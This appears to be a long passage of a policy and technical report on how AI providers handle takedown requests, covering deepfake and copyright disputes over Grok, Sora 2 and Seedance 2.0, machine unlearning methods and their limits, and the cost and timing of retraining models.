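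These figures don't show how much harm a faster response to one person would have prevented. If X had blocked only edits of the woman who complained on 5 January, nearly all of the other images would still have appeared. The numbers for an individual are much smaller. Mr. Deepfakes, a large forum for fake sexual videos, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, or about 11 per person. If users made ten fake pictures of the singer a day, a three-hour delay would add about one, a 48-hour delay 20, and a 30-day delay 300. But even one picture can do serious damage if enough people see it, and people can keep sharing it throughout the delay.

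### OpenAI's Sora 2

OpenAI launched Sora 2, a video generator with its own social app, on 30 September 2025. Under its rules, living people had to agree before anyone could use their likeness. Users could depict historical figures without permission, and film studios had to opt out if they didn't want their characters to appear.

Videos of Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a shop and fleeing the police soon spread widely. On 8 October, his daughter, Bernice King, publicly asked people to stop, according to Primetimer. OpenAI and King's estate announced a block late on 16 October, as reported in Michigan Public's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'* (2025). That was eight days after her request and 16 days after the launch. The date of the estate's complaint to OpenAI isn't public, so the company may have acted faster than this suggests.

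OpenAI said there were "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures but accepted that families should have the final say. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2*, notes that it wasn't clear whether each family would have to make its own request. Zelda Williams had asked people to stop making videos of her father, the actor Robin Williams, before Bernice King made the same plea for her father, but the block OpenAI announced was for Martin Luther King Jr.

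OpenAI's app made videos of the actor Bryan Cranston without his consent, although the company's rules already prohibited this. Cranston took the matter to his union, SAG-AFTRA. On 20 October, 20 days after the app's launch, he and OpenAI issued a joint statement with the union and several talent agencies, in which OpenAI expressed regret and said it had strengthened its safeguards (SAG-AFTRA, 2025). The response time is unknown because nobody has published the date of Cranston's complaint.

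The studios got an earlier but less complete response. Disney had opted out before the launch, and users reported that they couldn't make videos of Spider-Man or Darth Vader, according to eWeek's *Sora 2 Can Generate Pikachu and Other Copyrighted Characters*. Studios that hadn't opted out found SpongeBob and Pikachu all over the app within a day. According to *OpenAI's "Sora" Sparks Copyright and Fair Use Debate* (2025), they had to name specific characters or flag particular videos and couldn't ask OpenAI to block everything they owned.

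On 3 October, three days after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised rights holders more control, and the company began adding blocks. By the eighth day, users were complaining that they could hardly make anything without getting an error message, according to 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2’s New Guardrails*. But the filters still let studio material through. A reporter for TheWrap easily made videos with a dancing Godzilla and with TIE fighters from *Star Wars*, according to *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Stresses Hollywood’s Uneasy Alliance With AI*. Disney's early request had apparently blocked Darth Vader but not his spacecraft, which suggests that a studio needs to list more than characters if it wants to protect a whole film.

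It is now hard to find out whether any of these blocks would have held for years, because OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close Sora. According to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, Sora had lost about half of its daily users and cost an estimated $1 million a day to run.

### ByteDance's Seedance 2.0

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, responded fastest in these disputes. It opened its video generator Seedance 2.0 to testers in China on Saturday 7 February 2026. On Monday 9 February, the technology influencer Pan Tianhong showed that the model could produce his voice from only a photo of his face. ByteDance announced the same day that users could no longer upload realistic photos or videos of people as references, according to TechNode's *ByteDance suspends Seedance 2.0 feature that turns facial photos into personal voices* (2026). People who wanted to appear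 in their own videos first had to record themselves to prove who they were.

Pan had an audience of millions, and his video was closer to a public demonstration than a request. The restriction covered only uploads, while Marketing-Interactive describes clips that Seedance could make from simple text prompts, including one of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt.

The film studios waited much longer. Disney sent ByteDance a letter on 13 February demanding that it stop using Disney's characters. Three days later ByteDance promised to strengthen its safeguards but gave no details, according to Republic World's *ByteDance Vows to Curb Unauthorised IP Use on AI Video Tool* (2026). The Motion Picture Association, which represents the major Hollywood studios, wrote on 20 February that it needed "far more than general statements". Its investigators were still finding new clips of its members' characters,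 as Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026) reports.

In mid-March, ByteDance postponed the worldwide launch of Seedance 2.0 while its engineers worked on safeguards against further infringement, according to CnTechPost's *ByteDance suspends global launch of Seedance 2.0 amid Hollywood copyright clash* (2026). ByteDance then released the model in stages through its video editor, CapCut. CapCut's *Unlocking New Creative Possibilities with Dreamina Seedance 2.0* (2026) says this version blocks protected characters and doesn't make videos from pictures of real faces. It had reached several countries by 25 March, 40 days after Disney's letter, and reached the United States on 7 April.

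Those 40 days aren't an exact measure of how long the filters took to build, because ByteDance also chose when to launch. It was also unclear that spring whether the new blocks applied to people who used Seedance through other companies' products, a gap that OpenAI's name filter had.

### Deciding and building

A company first has to decide to act, and then its engineers have to make the restriction work. Outsiders can see when a company announces something but not when it decided, so this table's split between the two steps is approximate.

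| Demand | Time until the company announced or promised a restriction | Further time until it took effect | Did the output return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's edits of real people | 14 days from the start of the surge | Probably one to eight days | Similar images did, and the app and website weren't covered |
| King on Sora 2 | 8 days from his daughter's plea | Apparently none | Not publicly known |
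| Cranston on Sora 2 | At most 20 days from the launch | None, according to OpenAI | Not publicly known |
| Studio characters on Sora 2 | 3 days from the launch | About 5 days for stricter blocks | Some did |
| Photos of real people on Seedance | Less than a day from Pan's video | At most a few days | CapCut had a similar limit in the spring |
| Studio characters on Seedance | 3 days from Disney's letter | 37 days, for the release abroad | Not publicly known |

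Most of the delay over Grok seems to have come from X being slow to decide to act. X restricted image generation to paying users on 8 January, so it could presumably have switched it off for everyone that day, or a week earlier. Instead, it spent the first days warning users. Vergnolle (2026) argues in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that xAI had removed safeguards or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. Plaintiffs suing the company make similar accusations. But Grok's safety team reportedly had only two or three people for most of 2025, so even if X had decided promptly, its filter might have been slow to arrive or unreliable.

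The delay over King was also mainly about policy. OpenAI already had rules and filters for living people but had chosen not to apply them to the dead. In Cranston's case, by contrast, the policy was in his favour from the start, but the filter failed.

The studios' experience with Seedance looks more like an engineering problem. ByteDance could stop the trick that Pan demonstrated by rejecting any realistic face, without having to recognise Pan. That rule is broad and fairly simple to enforce. Disney wanted a narrower result, a model that could still draw cartoon animals and space battles but none of Disney's, which requires a filter that recognises a very large number of characters.

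A provider can therefore often act fastest by switching off a whole feature, but everyone who uses it lawfully loses it too. Switching it off makes sense when the feature is producing thousands of sexualised images an hour. Doing so for one request from the singer would be much harder to justify, so she will usually have to wait for a more precise fix.

### Requests without publicity

Of the people in these cases, the woman who complained about Grok on 5 January is most like an ordinary requester. Conger and colleagues don't report whether X deleted her picture. The TAKE IT DOWN Act did not require platforms to remove images until May 2026. If that requirement had been in force and her picture was explicit enough to be covered, a valid request on 5 January would have given X until 7 January to remove it.

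Going to a regulator can take much longer. Arve Hjalmar Holmen's complaint about ChatGPT, which noyb filed in March 2025, was still pending in early 2026. Even in a case as famous as Grok's, the European Commission's investigation of X had no outcome by 3 December 2026, 11 months after the surge. Ofcom said in October that X had become faster at moderating hate and terrorist posts, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), but those posts are hosted material.

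The companies' own promises are vague about timing. Altman wrote that Sora's changes would come "soon", according to Cartoon Brew. CapCut announced in-app reporting and cooperation with rights holders but gave no response time. Data protection law sets a deadline for erasure requests regardless of what a company promises, but a studio complaining about a character or a singer complaining about a new clip often has no such deadline.

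The MPA set its own deadline, giving ByteDance one week, until 27 February, to confirm in writing which steps it had taken. The singer could also set a deadline in her letter, but a service that receives only her letter has much less reason to meet it. ByteDance faced threats of legal action from every major Hollywood studio.

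## Removing a person or work from the weights

Filters leave a model unchanged, which isn't enough for a publisher that, like GEMA, wants its lyric removed from the model itself. A provider can try to meet that demand with machine unlearning, which alters a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned the lyric. One round of unlearning takes seconds or minutes on small models, but it is much less certain that the lyric will be gone afterwards or that it won't return.

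### Removing data and suppressing outputs

"Unlearning" can mean removing the influence of particular data, so that the weights end up as if a song lyric, for example, had never been in the training files. It can also mean suppressing an output, so that a chatbot stops reciting the lyric, whatever its weights contain. Bogen and colleagues, who presented a shorter version of their paper at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, warn that confusing these aims leads people to expect too much of unlearning.

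A provider can stop a model from reproducing a work without removing the influence of a particular copy, and vice versa. Training a chatbot to refuse requests for a song lyric suppresses the output but may leave the words in the weights. Deleting the publisher's lyric sheet and training a new model removes that file's influence, but the new model may still have learned the song from fan sites.

Removal has a precise definition, which Sarwar, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio*, set out in their survey of the field. It compares the unlearned model with one that the provider trained from scratch without the lyric. For every possible result R, two conditions must hold:

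P(retrained model gives R) ≤ e^ε × P(unlearned model gives R) + δ

P(unlearned model gives R) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model gives R) + δ

If ε and δ are both zero, the two models are statistically identical. If ε is 0.1 and δ is one in a million, and the retrained model would practically never output the lyric, then the unlearned model may output it at most about once in a million attempts.

Few methods for generative models come with such a guarantee. Bogen and colleagues note that nearly all the methods with proofs were developed for simpler models, such as those that sort pictures into categories. Most unlearning methods for chatbots and image generators change the weights but only make an output less likely. A provider could alter its model and still breach an order like the one in Munich, because some form of the lyric might remain.

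### Making a lyric less likely

To make the chatbot unlearn the lyric, a provider prepares a "forget set" containing the lyric and a "retain set" of material the chatbot should still handle well, such as other songs, reviews and ordinary conversation. It then measures the model's loss on each set. For text, the loss is usually the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives the correct next token. The loss on the lyric is about 0.01 if the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.99, and about 4.6 if it gives each a probability of 0.01.

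Ordinary training lowers the loss. The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, raises it on the forget set. Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, write each step as:

new weights = old weights + η × g(forget)

Here g(forget) is the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the loss on the lyric fastest, and η is the step size. After a few steps, the chatbot is less likely to continue "Paper lanterns hum" with "above".

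The trouble is that the same weights also help the chatbot write about other lanterns and harbours. The loss has no upper limit either, so the method keeps pushing long after the chatbot has stopped reciting the song, and the model can end up producing nonsense. Researchers therefore usually add a term for the retain set and minimise:

−loss(forget) + λ × loss(retain)

A larger λ protects other abilities better but makes the lyric harder to remove.

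A more stable variant from 2024, negative preference optimisation (NPO), weakens the push as the lyric becomes less likely. If r is the lyric's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the original one, NPO minimises the average of:

(2/β) × ln(1 + r^β)

Compared with gradient ascent, this multiplies the push by 2r^β / (1 + r^β). The factor is 1 at the start, when r is 1, and approaches zero as r falls. For a 50-token passage with a starting probability of 0.99 per token and a β of 0.1, the value in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025), the push drops to 18% of its original strength when the probability per token reaches about 0.62, and to 2% at 0.39. At 0.62, the chance of reciting the passage exactly is already below one in ten billion, so there is little reason to push harder.

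NPO compares the current model with the original, so it has to keep both in memory. A later version, SimNPO, needs only the current model, which halves the memory the models take up, according to *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026).

Another approach, gradient surgery, deals directly with conflicts between the two sets. Mandal and Gottwald train the model on the retain set but first subtract the part of each step that would also affect the forget set:

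g(adjusted) = g(retain) − [g(retain)·g(forget) / g(forget)·g(forget)] × g(forget)

The dots stand for a measure of how far two directions overlap. In a model with two weights, if the retain gradient is (3, 1) and the forget gradient is (1, 0), the adjusted gradient is (0, 1), so the step changes only the second weight, which doesn't affect the lyric. Mandal and Gottwald tested this idea, and a faster version of it, on image generators rather than chatbots.

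### Redirecting a name in an image generator

Image generators allow a quicker kind of edit. Suppose a generator can draw the singer when a user types her name. It first turns the name into a list of numbers. Layers called cross-attention then multiply this list by a grid of weights and use the result to steer the picture. A provider can change these weights so that the singer's name has the same effect as the word "person".

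Write s for the numbers that represent her name, p for those that represent "person", and K for the names and phrases that should keep working. The provider looks for the change Δ that minimises:

‖(W + Δ)s − Wp‖² + ‖ΔK‖²

The left-hand term measures how far her name still is from "person", and the right-hand term measures how much the edit disturbs everything on the keep list. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) calls methods of this type "closed-form", because a formula gives the answer directly, without training. With an empty keep list, for example, one solution is Δ = W(p − s)sᵀ / (sᵀs), where sᵀ is s written as a row.

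A simplified example with two numbers per name shows how this can go wrong. Suppose "person" is (1, 0), the singer is (1, 1) and her backing vocalist is (1, 0.3), and W initially leaves these numbers unchanged. If only "person" is on the keep list, the best edit sets the second number to zero. The singer becomes (1, 0), as intended, but so does the vocalist, whom nobody asked to remove. Real generators use hundreds of numbers per word, which makes two people much easier to separate, but a name that isn't on the keep list can still change.

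The edit also changes only how the model responds to typed prompts, so it wouldn't stop the video service from animating an uploaded photo of the singer. It is better suited to fictional characters, art styles and celebrities that a model can draw from a name alone.

### How long the methods take

The table gives run times that researchers measured in 2026. The H100, H200 and H800 are Nvidia chips for data centres.

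| Method | Model and approximate size | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-form edit | Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1 billion weights | One H100 | 13 seconds |
| Gradient ascent | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | One H200 | 12 minutes |
| SimNPO | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | One H200 | 15 minutes |
| NPO | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | One H200 | 18 minutes |
| Four methods that retrain all the weights a little | Llama 2, 7 billion | One H800 | 13 to 58 minutes, including tests |

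The closed-form figure comes from Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference*. They found that methods which train the image generator further take minutes per request. The Llama 3.1 times are from *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026), and the Llama 2 times are from *Nullify* (2026). Unlearning doesn't require a data centre. *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (2026) used gaming cards and trained only a small set of added weights, which took about 8 minutes per target with gradient ascent and 15 with NPO.

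The leading commercial chatbots are much larger than these models, but computing power probably isn't the main obstacle for them either. If a model had 100 times as many weights as Llama 3.1 8B and the work grew in proportion, NPO would take about 30 hours on one chip, or half an hour on 64 chips that shared the work perfectly. These estimates may be too high, because in *UnlearningSoup* (2026), three common methods needed only 3.3 to 3.5 times as much computation on a Llama model with 8 billion weights as on one with 1 billion.

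Testing takes longer than the unlearning itself. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) describes an extra training pass that makes unlearned material harder to recover. On a model with 8 billion weights, the pass took about 10 minutes on one small machine, but about five hours with its tests included. A provider that quotes only the unlearning time could therefore leave out most of the work.

### Damage to related knowledge

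Researchers have measured the side effects since at least 2024, when two widely used benchmarks, TOFU and MUSE, appeared. TOFU uses invented authors. Researchers train a model on questions and answers about them, then try to make it forget some of them. Because the authors don't exist, researchers can easily train a comparison model on data that never mentions them. MUSE uses news articles and books, and checks separately whether a model still reproduces the text, whether it retains information from the text, whether someone could tell that the text was in its training data, and whether it still works well otherwise.

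The damage often affects material close to the target. In CoTaEval, for example, all four unlearning methods made the model lose some of the facts in the news articles. Image models have a similar problem when two people appear in the same picture. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) tested prompts for pictures of two celebrities, one to be removed from the model, such as Elon Musk, and one to be kept. Most existing methods either changed the entire image or failed to suppress the target. Carrying out the singer's takedown request might therefore worsen the pictures fans get of her duet partner.

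Newer methods try to undo the unnecessary damage. The method in *Not Every Change Is Necessary* (2026) first finds a change that makes the model forget, then brings the model's behaviour as close to the original as it can without undoing the forgetting. In a test on a Llama 2 model that had been copying passages almost word for word, this method left less copying and more general knowledge than the others compared.

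### What happens after hundreds of requests

A provider with millions of users will receive more than one request. If it edits the model for every request, each edit after the first starts from weights that earlier edits have disturbed. According to *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026), a model loses more of its usefulness for the same amount of forgetting when requests follow one another than when each starts from a fresh copy. The gap widens as requests accumulate.

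Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *FIT to Forget*, ran one of the longest tests so far. They generated 600 examples of personal information, copyrighted text and harmful content, trained models on them, and then processed 300 removal requests one at a time. They compared the results with a model that had never seen the 300 removed examples. A score of 1 means that the unlearned model behaved just like the comparison model, and 0 means that it behaved very differently, for example because it had forgotten far too much. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

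| Method | Match on removed material | Match on kept material | General knowledge (MMLU) | Maths problems (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 66.0% | 58.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 24.4% | 0.0% |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 0.55 | 0.48 | 62.2% | 47.1% |
| NPO | 0.12 | 0.09 | 58.4% | 50.8% |
| NPO with a retain term | 0.59 | 0.60 | 61.2% | 53.0% |
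| FIT | 0.73 | 0.71 | 65.6% | 57.0% |

After gradient ascent, the model scored 24.4% on MMLU, which is no better than guessing on a multiple-choice test with four options. FIT, the researchers' own method, did best by skipping text that repeated earlier requests, choosing a gentler or harsher method for each new one, and changing only the most relevant quarter of the model's layers. On the larger Qwen3 14B it scored 0.89 on removed material, but the model's maths score was about 10 points below the comparison model's.

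That is real progress, though 300 requests is few for a popular chatbot. It also isn't clear how well such methods carry over to other tests. In *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026), two methods designed for successive requests failed to maintain both forgetting and usefulness as requests accumulated.

Closed-form edits also interfere with one another. Wu and colleagues removed 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one after another, and had a separate AI model name the people in the resulting pictures. When they used UCE, an older closed-form method, the recognition model identified none of the removed celebrities, but also none of the 100 who should have stayed, because the generator was producing black images or noise. *Editing Massive Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* had already reported in 2024 that UCE corrupted the generator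 by the time it had erased 500 artists' styles, while another method could erase 1,000.

Wu and colleagues trace the damage to two causes. Every edit redirects a name to the same word, "person", so small disturbances to that word add up. The edits can also interfere with each other, and the number of possible overlaps grows roughly with the square of the number of edits, from 45 pairs with 10 edits to 4,950 with 100. Their method keeps the meaning of "person" fixed and keeps each new edit away from the directions that earlier ones changed.

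After 100 removals with this method, the AI judge named the removed celebrities in 3.5% of pictures, down from 88%. It recognised celebrities who hadn't been removed in 65.9%, compared with 70.6% before. But on Stable Diffusion 2.1, which uses a different text encoder, it named the removed celebrities in 34.2% of pictures. If the singer were one of them, about a third of the pictures made with her name might still show her. The researchers haven't tested the method on newer image generators, though *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) applied a similar edit to the more recent FLUX in a few seconds.

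### When removed material comes back

Providers often train a model further after release, to update it or teach it new skills. If unlearning has only hidden the lyric, this training can bring it back. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), researchers made a Llama 2 model forget invented authors from TOFU, then trained it on the same material again. After gradient ascent, NPO or training to answer "I don't know", the model recovered the information quickly. The paper's own method slowed the recovery, but less than retraining without the material did.

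Even if a provider keeps the lyric out of later training data, harmless data can have a similar effect. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that unlearned models tended to recover forgotten content even when the new training data didn't include it. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which small amounts of loosely related material were enough to bring such content back, which suggests that the unlearning methods had suppressed the knowledge rather than erased it.

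The results vary by dataset. Mandal and Gottwald compared their unlearned image models with models trained from the start without the unwanted pictures. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the unlearned model took longer than the comparison model to relearn the missing digit, a sign that little of it remained. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos, the unlearned model relearned a removed category of faces faster than the comparison model, so it probably still contained some information about those faces. Faces are much more complex than digits, and the singer's case is closer to CelebA.

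Tran and Woo (2026) measure this speed in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*. They retrain the unlearned model on the forgotten data and, after each step, record how far its error still is from that of a model that has fully learned the data. The delay is the sum of these differences. Suppose two models start with an error of 80%. If the first falls to 40%, 10% and 0% over the next three steps, its total is 130 points. If the second falls to 70%, 60% and 50%, its total is 260. The two models have the same error before retraining, but the first probably retained more of the material.

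Their own unlearning method is meant to increase the delay. It uses gradient ascent and a retain term, and at each step it also shrinks the existing weights slightly and mixes in random ones to disrupt any traces the other steps have left.

Removed material can also return without any training. Companies often compress models to run them on cheaper hardware, for example by rounding each weight to one of 16 values. According to *Forgetting That Sticks*, the gaps between those values were about 0.0008 in a Llama model, and several unlearning methods changed the weights by less than that on average. Rounding can therefore erase many of the changes. A provider should test the compressed version that people will use as well as the one it edited.

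Removal in most of these experiments may also be easier than in a real request, because researchers usually teach a model some new material and remove it soon afterwards. A famous lyric may have appeared hundreds of times during the original training, mixed with reviews, covers and quotations, so its traces could be more widespread.

### Why unlearning doesn't match what the law asks

Better algorithms wouldn't solve every problem. Bogen and colleagues identify five mismatches between what people want from unlearning and what it can do. Two arise because neither removal nor suppression achieves the other. The other three concern the gap between a model and its outputs, the gap between outputs and how people use them, and unintended side effects.

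Deleting data doesn't guarantee that similar outputs will stop, because a generative model can combine what it learned from other material. For example, a provider might retrain its chatbot without a singer's medical records but with the records of many similar patients. A user who enters the singer's age, symptoms and other public details may still get a correct guess about her illness. Users can also supply the deleted information themselves. If someone pastes half of a deleted song lyric into a chat, the model can use those words in its response.

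A provider could delete more, but it is hard to know where to stop. Bogen and colleagues suggest that a company could in theory prevent pictures of Spiderman by removing everything about comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue, and the human form. That might work, but it would ruin the generator for many other purposes.

An algorithm can't settle whether a copy infringes copyright, because infringement can depend on the copy's purpose as well as its similarity to the original. A model can't determine from the words alone whether a user wants a song's chorus for a karaoke site or a critical essay, and unlearning the chorus would remove it for both uses.

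For these reasons, Bogen and colleagues want judges and regulators to ask whether a company made reasonable best efforts. If it removed the specific data from its model and took sensible steps to suppress related outputs, they would not expect massive fines just because something similar still appeared. They also doubt that the technology will improve significantly soon. Results from 2026 suggest that they were somewhat too pessimistic about speed and successive requests, at least for small models, though faster editing doesn't help anyone decide which songs are too similar.

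For the publisher, "best efforts" has the same weakness as "feasible" in the NO FAKES bill, since a company could use it as an excuse for doing little. The standard would work better if companies had to disclose which method they used, what they tested and how often the lyric still appeared.

### The case for approximate unlearning

Many researchers who work on unlearning accept that it can't reproduce a retrained model exactly, but don't think it has to. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Unlearning*, argue that matching a retrained model is neither necessary nor sufficient for stopping an output. They would judge a method by its results. In simplified form, their goal is to minimise:

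change to other behaviour + μ × cost

subject to the condition that the unwanted material appears with a probability of no more than ε, even when users rephrase their requests. The number μ sets how much the cost matters.

This fits many takedown requests well. If the publisher only wants the chatbot to stop reciting its lyric, the two sides could agree on a set of prompts and a maximum rate, such as one recital in 10,000 attempts. They would still have to agree on what counts as a recital, and nobody can test every possible rephrasing. This approach is also poorly suited to erasure requests, for the same reason that a filter is.

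In *CURaTE*, Bae, Lee and Yang (2026) go further and leave the weights unchanged. They argue that editing is too slow, because private information remains exposed while it runs, and that the damage grows with each request. Their system stores every removal request as a list of numbers. It compares each user's question with the stored requests and refuses to answer if one is similar enough. They tested it on questions about 30 real people, adding three people's requests at each of ten stages, and rephrased the questions so the system couldn't rely on exact matches.

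Bae and colleagues call this "behavioral unlearning". In practice it is an output-side fix, with the usual drawbacks.

The best argument for changing the weights, even imperfectly, is that the change stays with the model wherever it runs. If a provider forgets to filter one product, or a user gets around the filter, unlearning may still make the lyric less likely to appear. But Xu and colleagues, who developed one of the better methods, warn that treating approximate unlearning as proof of deletion could create "a false sense of security".

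### What a provider can do in hours or weeks

Within hours of deciding to act, a provider with suitable tools can edit a small image generator so that a celebrity's name produces images of someone else, or make a small language model much less likely to output a particular lyric, and run basic tests. The provider should keep the filter on, since the edit may fail for prompts that the tests didn't cover.

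For a commercial chatbot, weeks are more realistic. The provider has to choose a method, adjust its settings, check that the model hasn't become worse at other tasks, and repeat its safety tests before release. The comparisons of several methods and model sizes in *Crossing the Margin Cliff* took about 195 hours on one machine. A large company could run them in parallel, but someone still has to examine the results. No company appears to have published how long removal takes for a model with millions of users, so the estimate of weeks is rough.

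The extra time also lets a provider handle requests in batches. Each month, it could return to the original weights and unlearn everything on its list at once, which should do less damage than making one edit on top of another. But it would have to keep the original model, which still contains the singer's address, and it would need a good reason to do so under data protection law.

Current methods can't guarantee that the lyric is completely removed, that it won't return after further training, or that the model can handle unlimited removal requests without being harmed. If the publisher's claim depends on the lyric being gone from the weights, the safest demand is still a model trained without it.

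## Retraining and replacing copies already distributed

If a provider trains a new model from random starting weights without the publisher's lyric sheet, the sheet can't influence the new model. The provider doesn't have to find the lyric in the old weights or prove that an edit removed it. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) compares this kind of retraining to giving the person who asked for removal a certificate.

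The certificate covers only what the provider actually left out. The lyric could still reach the new model through copies on fan sites, or through training text written by an old model that had memorised it. Anthropic (2026) lists text generated by other models among the training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The provider should therefore search for the lyric in any model-generated training text as well as in the pages it collected from the web.

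### What retraining takes

To retrain a model, a provider has to clean the data, train the model on general text (pretraining), teach it to follow instructions (post-training), test it and release it. Large companies rarely publish how long each step takes, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that an open model with 32 billion weights took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, with about 47 days for pretraining and nine for post-training. At $2 per chip per hour, the run cost $2.75 million.

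Those 56 days include crashes and restarts but not the earlier research, so they are a reasonable estimate of how long it takes to repeat a run with a known recipe. Another open model, *EngGPT2* (2026), had a smaller budget of about 250,000 chip-hours, or €500,000.

For other models, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate the cost as:

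cost = calculations needed ÷ (chip's peak speed × share of that speed achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Suppose retraining a model takes 10^25 calculations, and each chip can do 9.89 × 10^14 a second but achieves a quarter of that. The run takes about 11.2 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs around $22 million, and 10,000 chips would finish it in 47 days.

The largest models cost far more. Denain and Wu put OpenAI's final training runs for the models it released at about $500 million in 2024, out of $5 billion spent on computing for research and development. Most of the rest went on experiments and other work that a company wouldn't have to repeat to leave out a lyric. Training costs have since kept growing by a factor of about 3.5 a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips to train GPT-6 Astra, its largest training run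 so far, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

Better equipment makes it quicker to repeat an old training run. The computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year, while Epoch AI finds that training time has grown only 1.4 times a year. If both trends hold, a company could repeat last year's three-month run on this year's equipment in about 25 days. It would have to divert that equipment from training its next model or serving its paying users.

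Testing and release add to the wait. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives 30 April 2026 as the model's knowledge cutoff, and the model came out four months later, on 3 September. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page, that model's training data end in January 2026, and Anthropic released it on 9 June. These dates are only a rough guide to when a removal request would be too late, because a company might still be able to delete a file after it stops collecting new ones.

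### How long a request waits for the next model

Suppose a provider releases a retrained model every four months and finalizes the training data one month before each release. A publisher whose takedown request arrives just before the data is finalized waits one month for a model that reflects it, while a publisher whose request arrives just after waits five months. If requests arrive evenly over time, half of the publishers wait three months or less, which is the longest response deadline under the GDPR.

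The general rule is:

share within the deadline = (deadline − gap between fixing the data and release) ÷ time between releases

The share can't go below zero or above 100%.

| Time between releases | Wait with a one-month gap | Share within three months | Share with a two-month gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1 to 3 months | 100% | 50% |
| 3 months | 1 to 4 months | 67% | 33% |
| 4 months | 1 to 5 months | 50% | 25% |
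| 6 months | 1 to 7 months | 33% | 17% |
| 12 months | 1 to 13 months | 17% | 8% |

If the gap is four months, as it apparently was for GPT-6 Astra, nobody gets a retrained model within three months, however often the company releases one. More frequent releases shorten the longest waits, but a company that needs four months per model has to work on two at once to release one every two months.

Retraining more often also spreads the cost of each run over fewer requests. If 1,000 requests arrive each month and a run costs $22 million, retraining every four months costs about $5,500 per request, and retraining every two months costs about $11,000. A company that was going to train a new model anyway pays much less, because the only extra work is finding and deleting the files.

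A new release doesn't always mean new training data. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives the same cutoff, January 2026, for Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. A takedown request sent that February might have come too late for all three. If a provider promises the publisher that the lyric will be gone "from the next model", the publisher should ask when the provider will finalize that model's training data.

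### Retraining only part of a system

Bourtoule and colleagues designed a way to avoid retraining everything. They call it SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training:

1. The provider divides its data into separate portions, or shards, and trains one model on each.
2. Within each shard, it adds the data a slice at a time and saves a copy of the model before each new slice.
3. When a user asks something, all the models answer, and the system combines their answers, for example by majority vote.
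4. When someone requests removal, the provider finds the slice that contains their data, goes back to the copy saved before it, and retrains that one model from there.

With S shards and R slices in each, a single removal is up to (R + 1) × S ÷ 2 times faster than full retraining. For 20 shards of 50 slices each, that is 510 times faster. The measured gains were much smaller because the researchers processed several requests together, and these fell in different shards. If K requests are spread at random, they affect an average of S × (1 − (1 − 1/S)^K) shards. The table adds that calculation to the results.

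| Training data | Requests | Shards affected, out of 20 | Speed-up | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records | 8 | 6.7 | 4.63 times | Under 2 points |
| Photos of house numbers | 18 | 12.1 | 2.45 times | Under 2 points |
| ImageNet, photos in 1,000 categories | 39 | 17.3 | 1.36 times | 19.45 points |

Once there are about three times as many requests as shards, dividing the data saves almost nothing, although the saved copies still help. Batching requests therefore reduces the benefit of SISA. A provider that collects requests for four months will probably have to retrain every shard.

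Accuracy on ImageNet fell because each model was trained on only a twentieth of the photos. Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the loss to about two points by starting from a model already trained on other data. But if someone asked to remove part of that other data, the provider would have to train a new starting model and retrain every shard from it.

SISA relies on each item being in only one shard, but copies of the publisher's lyric may be in many. If 100 copies of a hit song are spread at random over 20 shards, all or nearly all of the shards will almost certainly contain at least one. The provider could search for copies beforehand and put them in the same shard, and do the same for other works likely to attract requests.

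Running 20 models for every answer would be expensive for a chatbot, and researchers still test SISA on much simpler systems. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026), for example, applies it to software that sorts images into categories. No large chatbot provider appears to have said that it uses SISA, but providers publish so little about their training that it is hard to be sure whether any do.

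### Keeping contested works out of the weights

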